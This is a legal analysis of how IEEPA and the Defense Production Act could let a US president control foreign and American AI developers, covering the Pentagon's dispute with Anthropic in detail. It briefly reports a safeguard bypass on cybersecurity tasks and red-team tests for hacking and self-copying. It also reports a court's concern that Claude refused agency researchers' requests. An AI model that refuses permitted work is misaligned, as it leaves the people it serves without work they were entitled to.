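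Congress has now written the investment program into statute, so it no longer depends on annual renewal. Paul, Weiss' *2025 Year in Review*, a law firm summary, reports that the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 created the statutory program, extended it to countries beyond China and added hypersonic technology. The Treasury enforces it with rules backed by possible IEEPA sanctions. If a future president let the 2023 emergency lapse, Congress's limits would remain.

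### *Learning Resources* and the limits of "regulate"

Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs over drug trafficking and, on imports from almost every country, over trade deficits. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. Small businesses and twelve states sued. On February 20, 2026, in its most important reading of the statute in decades, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

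Roberts wrote for a majority that included Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson. The government's case depended on two words in section 1702, "regulate" and "importation". The majority replied that to regulate ordinarily means to control by rules, and that the government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA also lets the president regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax. Section 1702's other verbs describe ways of sanctioning foreigners or controlling Americans engaged in foreign commerce, none of which raises revenue.

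The government also argued that a president who may ban imports entirely must also be able to take the milder step of taxing them. The majority answered that tariffs are "different in kind, not degree" from the powers in the list. This is the most useful part of the opinion for AI, because it means a president could not use IEEPA to charge a Chinese AI company a fee for each American customer, even though banning the same service would at least be a type of action the statute lists.

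Six justices rejected the tariffs, but only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, the government needs clear authorization from Congress before claiming a power of great economic or political importance. The three refused to make an exception for emergency laws. Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, thought that an ordinary reading of the text was enough to reject the tariffs. Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito, argued in dissent that the text did authorize them. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) points out that only the parts of the opinion that a majority joined are binding.

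An order that blocks a foreign AI company's property would therefore have a much stronger legal basis than the tariffs did, because the statute names that power and presidents have used it against other foreign companies for decades. It is harder to predict whether courts would uphold more inventive orders, such as one that allowed a foreign model into the country only after it passed a government safety test. IEEPA lets the president act through "licenses", but the Court expressly declined to set the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

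The Court also left open whether judges can review the emergency finding. The government claimed that they cannot. Roberts cited that claim as a reason to doubt that Congress had handed over so much power, but only Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. The majority took the declarations as given and ruled only on what the president could do under them, without deciding whether trade deficits that had lasted for years were "unusual and extraordinary". A challenger to an AI emergency could cite the decision against a particular order, but it offers no binding precedent against the finding itself.

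Section 1702(c) lets the government show a judge classified evidence without showing it to the other side, but it does not "confer or imply any right to judicial review". If the evidence for an AI emergency were a classified test of a foreign model, a company challenging the government in court might never see the test.

### A foreign developer's model

Suppose a Chinese company releases a model that can break into American banks, sells access to it online and publishes the weights for anyone to download. This threat would easily meet the source test. The president could freeze the company's American bank accounts, stop American customers from paying it and forbid American cloud companies to run its service.

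How quickly an order takes effect would depend on its form. An asset freeze can take effect as soon as the president signs it. Trump's August 2026 order on foreign electrical equipment also relies on IEEPA, but it imposed no immediate restrictions, according to the law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders potential restrictions on certain foreign electric power equipment* (2026). The Energy Department first had to write rules by December 24. An AI attack could be over before such rules took effect.

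The Berman amendment would be the main obstacle to banning the company's public chatbot, for the same reason it protected TikTok. A ban limited to the model's use as an agent inside banks, power companies and government contractors would be easier to defend, because an agent that operates software does more than deliver information.

The published weights would cause a different problem, because thousands of Americans might already have copies and IEEPA applies only to property in which a foreigner has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Treasury could not sanction certain parts of the Tornado Cash cryptocurrency software, because nobody could alter or control them any longer and so they were not property that anybody could own. A person running downloaded weights on a home computer would make the same argument. The government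 could reply that the Chinese company still has rights under its license, and this reply would be stronger if the license restricted commercial use. Even if the government won, it would still have to find the copies.

Some proposals concern foreign companies that copy an American model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. They sometimes collect these answers by sending millions of questions through false accounts. An analysis in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, recommends a new IEEPA sanctions order against Chinese distillation as part of a gradual escalation that also includes export restrictions and two other government blacklists. IEEPA suits this purpose fairly well because the president could freeze a company's assets as a penalty for fraud without restricting anyone's right to receive information. A rule against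 sending chatbot answers to China might violate the Berman amendment.

Members of Congress also want legislation on distillation. The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026) calls the unauthorized acquisition of a closed model's capabilities by "persons of concern" a threat. An amendment by Representative Huizenga (2026), in *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, uses nearly the same words. If Congress enacted such a finding, it would be harder for a court to doubt a president who declared an emergency over distillation.

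### Stolen weights

If foreign spies copied the weights of an American frontier model, the president would have ample authority to punish them. The cyber emergency already allows sanctions for stealing trade secrets through computer intrusions. The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* also has sections on economic espionage in cyberspace and the theft of Americans' trade secrets. The Treasury could freeze the thieves' assets and threaten to do the same to any foreign company that hosted the model or bought access to it. Banks and cloud companies in allied countries often obey such sanctions because they need access to the dollar.

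But a hostile government with its own chips could run the stolen model in its own data center without any transaction passing through the United States. IEEPA could still deny the thieves some of what they needed, such as replacement chips or paying customers, though this would hurt a criminal gang more than China.

Whether the threat comes from abroad depends partly on who stole the weights. If an American employee leaked them to the internet out of conviction, the threat would originate in the United States, even if foreigners also downloaded them. The president would have a stronger case for declaring an emergency over a particular foreign group using the weights, because that threat clearly comes from abroad.

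### An American developer with foreign ties

Frontier developers in the United States have foreign investors, engineers and customers. A president who wanted to control one of them might argue that these ties provide the foreign interest that IEEPA requires.

Foreign investment in an American AI company gives the president less power over the company than it might seem. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX, for example, joined OpenAI's funding round in October 2024. The president could probably freeze a foreign investor's shares or stop further investment, since the shares are plainly property in which a foreigner has an interest. Claiming power over the whole company would be a much larger step, because American law ordinarily treats a corporation's assets as belonging to the corporation and not to its shareholders. The Treasury automatically treats a company as blocked only when sanctioned persons own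 at least half of it. The government could cite the Global Relief decision, but that case involved a charity that allegedly served foreign beneficiaries, which is a poor comparison for a company with a minority foreign shareholder.

The president has a better basis for restricting an American developer's sales to customers abroad. The Supreme Court's description of IEEPA in *Learning Resources* included "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". Under an emergency over foreign hackers, the president could plausibly forbid an American developer to sell a model capable of hacking to customers in certain countries, subject to the Berman amendment. The purpose test would make the order harder to defend if it also barred sales to customers in the United States.

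In June 2026, the government restricted foreign access to two AI models without declaring an emergency. Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* reported that Anthropic received an export-control directive on June 12 to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for "any foreign national", including its own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure compliance. It said the government was worried about a way around the safeguards on cybersecurity tasks, which the company considered a narrow problem. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the directive the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

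Export controls come from a permanent law and can apply when a foreigner gains access to controlled technology inside the United States. That law does not require a finding of an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, and the Berman amendment does not limit it. A president would therefore have good reason to try export controls before IEEPA when dealing with an American developer that has foreign staff and customers. Anthropic's response suggests that an order about foreigners can shut a model down for everyone if the developer cannot quickly separate its users by nationality.

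IEEPA is of little use when the foreign ties are incidental. If an American company trained a dangerous model in Texas, the threat would come from the model and the company's decisions, and a foreign engineer on the staff would not change that. The president could argue that the danger is foreign because other countries might one day steal the model. That argument might justify restrictions on the thieves, but the purpose test makes it a weak justification for halting the training run.

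## Ordering American AI companies to serve national defense

A frontier developer in Texas is mostly beyond the reach of IEEPA, but the Defense Production Act (DPA) applies to it directly, usually without a declared emergency. The act's compulsory powers, in Title I, are strongest when the government wants priority in buying something a company already sells. The government's authority to use them to change what a company sells is much less certain, and the Pentagon came close to testing it against Anthropic in February 2026.

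### Priority, acceptance and allocation

Title I's main powers are in the U.S. Code section *Priority in contracts and orders*. The president can require a company to perform certain contracts ahead of its other work, and can require any company capable of performing those contracts to accept them. The president can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities", which means deciding who gets them and on what conditions.

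Each of these orders is allowed only if the president deems it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Because this test depends on the president's own judgment, a court would have little basis for ruling that an order was unnecessary.

The priority power does not cover employment contracts. The government could make an AI company serve the Pentagon first, but it could not use this power to stop the company's engineers from resigning.

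Federal agencies use the priority power routinely. NDIA, a defense industry association, credits it with speeding up deliveries of body armor and mine-resistant vehicles. The government has used the allocation power much less. During the Korean War, it used the power to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers, but it has used it little since, apart from the pandemic (Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). Rozenshtein, a law professor, quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, who called the allocation power's wording the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

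The president must meet a stricter test to control the "general distribution" of a material in the civilian market. The president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without disrupting the normal market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The Congressional Research Service describes both findings as conditions on Title I as a whole, but the statute requires them only for controlling civilian distribution. The president would need to make them before dividing all of Nvidia's chips among hospitals, banks and the military, but not before ordering Nvidia to fill a Pentagon purchase first.

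Trump met even the stricter test in one sentence on March 18, 2020, when he found that masks and ventilators satisfied the statute's criteria. In the next sentence, he let the health secretary add other items. A president could make the same finding about AI chips just as briefly.

### What counts as national defense

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* describe national defense as a list of government programs, and Congress has lengthened the list several times since 1950.

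| Year | What Congress added | An AI program it might support |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Construction, stockpiling and military aid to other countries | A government reserve of AI chips |
| 1970 | Space | Models that help operate satellites |
| 1994 | Emergency preparedness under the main disaster-relief law | Preparing for an AI-caused blackout |
| 2003 | Protecting and restoring critical infrastructure | Repairing hospital networks after an AI attack |
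| 2009 | Homeland security, and help with other countries' critical infrastructure | Keeping terrorists from using a model to plan an attack |

The 2003 addition matters most for AI. The Defense Production Act (DPA) defines critical infrastructure as systems, "whether physical or cyber-based", whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health. Banks, hospitals and power grids fit this definition. The Congressional Research Service (2020) noted that the DPA now covers recovery from natural hazards, terrorist attacks and other emergencies as well as military preparedness.

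The list still has limits. A president would have trouble naming a program on it to justify an order for cheaper consumer chatbots, but not to justify an order for a developer's help in defending the banking system. A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would lengthen the list again.

### A rated order from start to finish

Presidents rarely sign Title I orders themselves. In March 2012, Barack Obama's Executive Order 13603 delegated most of this authority to cabinet departments according to the type of resource. The Commerce Department received responsibility for industrial goods and services, which include chips and computing. It runs the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which allows certain other agencies to put priority ratings on their own contracts. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* limits these ratings to approved programs, such as military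 production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

Suppose that a criminal group's AI agents are breaking into American hospitals, and the Department of Homeland Security wants an American developer's model to find the weaknesses first. A rated order would go roughly like this:

1. The homeland security secretary determines in writing that protecting hospital networks is necessary or appropriate to promote national defense. If an approved program already covers the work, officials can skip this step.
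2. A contracting officer adds a priority rating and a delivery date to the contract. Most rated orders carry the rating DO, which puts them ahead of commercial work. A few urgent military programs carry DX, which puts them ahead of DO orders too.
3. The developer accepts or rejects the order in writing. It normally has 15 working days for a DO order, but the deadline can be much shorter in an emergency. If it cannot deliver on time, it must offer the earliest date it can manage.
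4. The developer reschedules other customers as far as necessary to meet the delivery date.
5. The developer puts the same rating on orders to its own suppliers. If it needs more computing power for the job, its cloud company must also give the order priority.
6. The developer delivers and the government pays. The developer cannot charge more, or impose worse terms, than it does for comparable orders.

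A company has some room to resist at the third step. Rozenshtein explains that under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. It may also reject an order from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. The department can override either ground for refusal.

A company that refuses without a valid ground can face criminal penalties. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties*, a willful violation of Title I carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, so the main pressure to comply comes from the prospect of prison and the government's ability to seek an injunction.

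Under 50 U.S.C. § 4557, nobody is liable for damages or penalties that result "directly or indirectly" from complying with a Defense Production Act order, even if a court later holds the order invalid. This would protect a cloud company if a customer sued it for delaying their work to comply with an order.

In *Hercules Inc. v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that this provision gives a company a defense in court but does not make the government repay the company's losses. The government had used the DPA to obtain Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, from two manufacturers that later sought reimbursement for the cost of settling veterans' lawsuits. If an AI developer's model caused deaths while the developer was filling a rated order, the developer would similarly have a defense but no right to reimbursement under the provision.

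Baker (2025), *Anthropic’s Settlement Shows the U.S. Can’t Afford AI Copyright Lawsuits*, urged Trump to invoke the act after Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, thought such suits helped China. An AI company training on books under a government order might well try to use the act's liability provision as a defense if authors sued. A court would probably ask what defense program the order served.

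### Chips, computing time and models

Chips are the easiest of the three for the government to order. They are products, so they are clearly "materials" under the act, and chipmakers already sell them to many buyers. A rated order could move the government to the front of Nvidia's queue, but it could not bind the factories in Taiwan that make most of the advanced chips American companies design. The government would mainly redirect chips already on the way, and other American buyers would wait longer.

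Cloud computing time also fits the act well, because "facilities" include buildings and "services relating to the use of any such building", which is a fairly accurate description of renting out a data center. A cloud company could probably fill a rated order faster than a chipmaker, since it can move customers between existing machines. If a frontier developer had reserved those machines for a training run, the run might have to wait. An order whose real purpose was to stop the run would raise different problems.

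The findings the president would need to ration computing time across the whole economy are less clear. The stricter test refers only to controlling a "material", and cloud computing is a service, so the government could argue that it needs no finding of scarcity. A cloud company would reply that the definition of materials includes services "ancillary" to using a product, and computing time is a way of using chips. The company's reading is better, because the government's would put fewer limits on rationing a service than on rationing the equipment used to provide it.

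The government can easily order access to a model only if it wants the same access that other customers can buy. Developers sell this access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send questions to the model. If a crisis overloaded the API, a rated order could put the people defending hospitals ahead of other users. Hardly anyone disputes that the act allows this.

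In an AI emergency, the government might also want a model that the developer has not released, or a copy of a model's weights to run on its own classified computers. The developer might be able to reject an order for an unreleased model, because the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order for an item that it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. It might be able to reject an order for the weights on similar grounds, since a developer that sells answers from its model may never have sold the model itself.

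The government's best argument that the act covers model weights is that it defines materials to include components and "technical information" connected with a product's use. The Commerce Department could also override the two-year rule. But a court might think it odd to order "priority" for something that has no other customers, and in that case the government would have to rely on its less tested powers.

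The government cannot use Title I to force a private company to help with chemical or biological warfare capabilities unless the president or a cabinet-level designee authorizes it. Obama gave that authority to the defense secretary, who cannot delegate it further. This restriction could matter for AI models with extensive knowledge of biology.

### Paying companies instead of ordering them

Under Title III, the president can make or guarantee loans, buy goods, promise to buy them later, or pay subsidies to expand production needed for national defense. For AI, this could mean paying for a chip factory or secure data centers. Title III would do little during a week-long attack, because factories take years to build.

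Normally, before the government buys or subsidizes a product under section 303, the president must personally determine that the product is essential to national defense, and the government must notify Congress of the shortage. Spending more than $50 million to address one shortage also requires an act of Congress. The president can waive these requirements during a declared emergency, as Trump did in March 2020 for medical supplies. In such an emergency, the president can also waive the duty to notify Congress before spending more than $50 million on loans and loan guarantees.

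A finding of a severe shortage also permits the waiver, so an emergency declaration is convenient here but not necessary. According to the Congressional Research Service, Biden invoked the waiver authority in 2023 for certain supply chains, and Trump invoked it in each of a series of energy determinations in April 2026.

The government has also begun to use Title III to buy stakes in companies. In July 2025 MP Materials, which mines rare earth elements, announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock and become its largest shareholder. Section 303 does not expressly authorize buying shares. If it nonetheless permits such purchases, a president could take a stake in an AI developer or chipmaker in the name of expanding supply.

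The petroleum determination of October 22, 2026, shows how little a president has to write to invoke the Defense Production Act. Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reported that Trump said industry could not provide enough capacity in time without federal help, and blamed "constrained financing, long lead times, permitting and infrastructure bottlenecks, and supply chain limitations". The memo named no projects. The United States was already the world's largest crude producer, at about 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025.

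The petroleum memo could become a determination about AI computing capacity with very few changes. Data centers also have long lead times, and their builders complain about permits and power. The memo only made companies eligible for money, so nobody had much reason to fight it. An equally short explanation for a compulsory order would face more scrutiny, because the company receiving it could sue.

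### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025. The terms barred the military from using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. That language conflicted with the limits in Anthropic's contract.

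On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. According to AP, the consequences of refusing could include losing the contract, being designated a supply chain risk, and receiving an order under the DPA. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that operated without human involvement. Neither side was publicly proposing to cross those limits, so the dispute was about who would set them.

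Democrats who generally support the act objected to the threat. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress had not passed the act to give Trump and Hegseth "tools to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Joel Dodge of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator told AP that the government had never used the act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe or to dictate its terms of service.

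Rozenshtein pointed out that the government might want the same Claude model without the contract's restrictions, or might want Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it would no longer refuse certain tasks. The legality of either demand depends on whether the DPA can force a company to supply a product it does not currently make, and on whether the requested version counts as a new product.

### Claude without the contractual limits

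The government's best argument is that removing a contractual restriction leaves the product unchanged, because the model keeps the same weights and abilities and only the terms of sale differ. If Anthropic rejected the order because the Pentagon refused its regular terms, the Commerce Department could override that ground for rejection. The government could also rely on the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, which seems to cover conditions of use directly.

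Anthropic would answer that its usage policy is part of its product, and that because no customer could buy Claude without one, the Pentagon was asking for a product that did not exist. The company could also point out that the ban on discriminating against rated orders stops it from offering the government worse terms than it offers comparable customers, but does not require it to offer better ones.

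Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation language "arguably tilts" the question toward the government, though he cited the legal researcher Charlie Bullock's view that neither side was sure to win. That seems right as far as the text goes. But officials have mostly used the allocation power to divide up scarce goods, which weakens the government's position. There was no shortage of Claude, and the Pentagon already had access to it. Using the power to rewrite one customer's contract would be new, even if the text can be read to allow it.

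A judge's reading of "conditions" would also depend on context. If hospitals were under attack and a contract clause prevented defenders from using a model to find the attackers, a judge would be more willing to read the word broadly than in a general disagreement about principle.

### A retrained Claude

An order to retrain a model is harder to defend. The government's best argument comes from the act's definition of services, which includes work needed for the "development" of a critical technology item. The president can designate any technology as critical if it is essential to national defense. On this view, retraining a model is a development service that the government can order like any other.

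Anthropic would reply that a model with different training is a different product. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, have taken the view that the act can force companies to accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make. But James Baker concluded that if Congress had intended this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The Commerce Department's rules tend to support his reading, since they let a company refuse to supply an item it does not sell. Anthropic could also invoke the major questions doctrine, though only three justices relied on it in the tariff case.

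In the closest precedent, the Justice Department tried in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. It relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that fills gaps in courts' powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused, because he thought the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The Defense Production Act puts the government in a stronger position because it expressly authorizes some compulsion. Still, the Apple case suggests judges dislike ordering a company to build something that undermines the design of its own product.

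Anthropic could also make a free speech argument. If choosing how to train a model is an editorial decision, an order to remove the model's objections to mass surveillance could compel the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some choices made through algorithms are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that principle extends. It is unclear whether it covers model training.

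Anthropic has the better argument on retraining. The definition of services describes what the president may prioritize or allocate, and does not clearly oblige a company to start a new kind of work. Retraining also depends on a small number of researchers, and the government could not use the priority power to make them stay, because that power does not cover employment contracts. If Anthropic already had a less restricted version of Claude for another customer, the government's case would be considerably stronger, because it would be asking for an existing product.

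### The refusal, the blacklist and the lawsuits

The Pentagon never issued the DPA order. On February 26, its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, set a deadline of 5:01 p.m. Eastern time the next day and threatened only to end the partnership and designate Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Rozenshtein had expected a company facing a formal order to comply under protest and seek a temporary restraining order, since defiance is a crime. He also thought the threat might work without an order, because several other AI companies had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, but it did not work on Anthropic.

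On deadline day Amodei held to both limits (Lawfare's *The Pentagon Goes to War with Anthropic* (2026)). Trump then posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation, with a six-month transition. Critics noticed that the Pentagon had contradicted itself by describing Claude both as a danger to its supply chain and as so important to national defense that the government might have to compel access to it.

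Three days later, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, called the move "political theater" and predicted it would fail. They were half right. On March 3, Hegseth made formal determinations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

On August 27 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic, striking down its designation under section 3252 of title 10, a military procurement law that concerns the risk of an "adversary" compromising a system. The judge also found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements about AI policy (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)) and issued a permanent injunction.

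Anthropic lost in Washington, where the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit on September 25 upheld the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The 2018 act covers risks from "any person", so the majority held that the government did not have to show that Anthropic was hostile. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that lives could be lost if a model refused during an operation.

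The majority also ruled that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. It found that the department's failure to follow the required procedures before the exclusion was harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 act as requiring malicious intent, as the military procurement law does.

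Neither court decided what the DPA allows, so the arguments over contractual limits and retraining remain open. The Washington ruling still matters to any company that receives a DPA demand, because it gives the Pentagon another way to punish a refusal. But a designation only excludes the company's product, so it would do little to help in an emergency where the government urgently needed the best available model to defend its networks.

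On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

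## Requiring reports from developers and letting competitors coordinate

The DPA also lets the president demand information (Section 705) and lets competitors cooperate under government supervision, with a defense against antitrust claims (Section 708). Neither power forces a company to sell anything, and the president can use either without declaring an emergency. Both would matter early in an AI crisis, when officials were still learning what a model could do and developers might need to share information.

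### The power to ask questions

Section 705 (50 U.S.C. §4555) authorizes the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" from any person. It covers reports, records, sworn testimony, and inspections of premises and property. An official could question a developer's safety team under oath about a test the company had never published. The National Security Agency's voluntary testing of new models gives the government no comparable power.

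The president may seek only information that the president considers necessary or appropriate for carrying out the DPA. The government must first define the purpose and scope of the inquiry and confirm that no agency already has adequate data. If a company asks for confidentiality, officials cannot publish its answers unless the president determines that secrecy would harm national defense.

A company that willfully refuses to answer faces the same penalties as one that defies a rated order, and a judge can order it to comply. An official who leaks confidential answers faces those penalties too. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would raise the maximum fine in both cases from $10,000 to $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service.

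### Section 4.2 of Biden's AI order

The government has used section 705 on frontier developers once. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from them. Section 4.2 of the order cited the DPA and set these initial thresholds:

| Subject | Threshold | What the company had to report |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | More than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training | Current and planned training, security measures, who held the weights, and safety-test results |
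| Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10<sup>23</sup> operations | The same |
| Computing clusters | 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second in one data center, with networking above 100 gigabits per second | Existence, location and total computing power |

The order targeted models that could perform well at dangerous tasks, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Nobody had a reliable way to identify those models before training, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. When Biden signed it, no publicly known model had crossed the general threshold. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about a fifth of that threshold.

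A cluster at the cluster threshold, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would reach the model threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs are much less efficient and would take longer.

The safety tests were red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful. Until the government wrote testing standards, companies had to report any tests they had run on certain subjects, including biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and whether the model could copy itself. An official deciding whether an AI emergency existed would want this kind of evidence.

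In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department was requiring the reports. That September the department proposed a permanent rule. Every quarter, companies would have had to notify the department of any training run over 10<sup>26</sup> operations or any sufficiently large cluster that they had under way or planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. The proposal would also have raised the networking threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second. The department knew of no more than 15 companies that would have to report.

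Quarterly reports would suit routine monitoring, but an official who suspected that a model was already attacking hospitals would need a subpoena with a much shorter deadline.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the Commerce Department never finished the rule. The revocation ended the reporting duty but did not change section 705. The department has long used that section to survey industries that supply the military, so it could probably send frontier developers a questionnaire without a new executive order.

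### The objection that Biden bypassed Congress

Critics of section 4.2 objected that Biden had started regulating AI without a vote in Congress, and the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order. The legal objection is that section 705 exists to help the government run the DPA's other programs, but no rated order or loan depended on the red-team results, so the reporting system was the entire program. If section 705 allows this, a president could demand regular reports from almost any industry that might one day matter to national defense. Grabow complains more broadly that the act has become "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention", although his main concern is subsidies.

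The government's best reply is that section 705 expressly allows the president to collect information to study whether American industry can support national defense. The military was already buying AI, and to judge whether the industry can supply reliable models, officials need to know how the models perform and how well companies protect them. Section 4.2 also restricted companies less than most regulation does. It required no license, set no limit on training, and allowed a company to release a model even after reporting that it had failed every test.

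This reply works well for the questions about computing clusters and the security of weights, which resemble those in an ordinary industrial survey. It is weaker for the tests on biological weapons, which concern public safety more than the military's supply of AI. The government could point out that the DPA's definition of national defense now includes homeland security. No court settled the matter before Trump revoked the order.

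The objection is also practical. Biden's reporting system lasted less than 15 months because it depended on one president's signature. In September 2025, California put the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations into a state law on frontier AI, which no governor can repeal alone.

A demand for information about one incident would be easier to defend than a permanent reporting system, because the government could state a clear purpose, such as finding out whether a particular model could hack into power companies, and the request would end when officials had the answer.

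### How a voluntary agreement works

Competitors who agree to limit what they make or sell risk breaking antitrust law. A company can face a criminal fine of $100 million, its executives can face ten years in prison, and private plaintiffs can recover triple damages. Section 708 (50 U.S.C. §4558) gives companies a defense if they and the government follow this procedure:

1. The president finds that conditions exist that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". The president can delegate the rest of the work to a Senate-confirmed official.
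2. That official consults the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at least ten days before approaching any company. The attorney general must also approve the approach.
3. The official announces each meeting in the Federal Register at least seven days ahead. Representatives of the attorney general and the FTC attend, and the government keeps a full transcript. It can close a meeting to protect sensitive information.
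4. The companies and the official write a voluntary agreement. They can add "plans of action" that describe in detail how the companies will carry it out.
5. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chair, must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose, and must publish that finding.
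6. The agreement can run for five years before officials have to justify it again. The attorney general and the FTC monitor it, and the attorney general can change or end it.

The defense covers the companies' discussions while they write the agreement and what they do afterward. It also applies to state antitrust laws. The company has to prove that it followed the procedure and stayed within the agreement. The defense would not cover a private phone call between two chief executives, even if they only discussed safety.

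Section 708 also gives companies a defense against breach-of-contract claims, but only if the breach resulted mainly from action taken "during an emergency" to carry out a voluntary agreement. The section doesn't specify who decides whether there is an emergency, so a presidential declaration would make this defense easier to use.

Most agreements have aimed to get more goods produced or delivered. The Maritime Administration uses them to arrange for commercial ships and tankers for the military. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used one to coordinate makers and distributors of medical supplies. Trump delegated the necessary authority in late March 2020, and the agreement took effect almost five months later, on August 17.

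The Pentagon is now trying to use section 708 for munitions. Roque (2026) reported in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* that Trump signed a memo on June 11 invoking the DPA and proposing voluntary agreements to relieve bottlenecks in production capacity and supply chains. Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant defense secretary responsible for industrial policy, had been pushing for the idea for nine months. He told a Washington audience that the agreements would let suppliers "communicate and work together, essentially collude", which shows why the statute involves antitrust officials.

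### Could frontier developers agree to slow down?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to embedding the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

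A company can admit evaluators without consulting its competitors, so that proposal needs no antitrust defense. Coordinating the pace of progress carries much more antitrust risk. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the major American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls. The case ended in a settlement that barred such agreements. Good intentions are not much of a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

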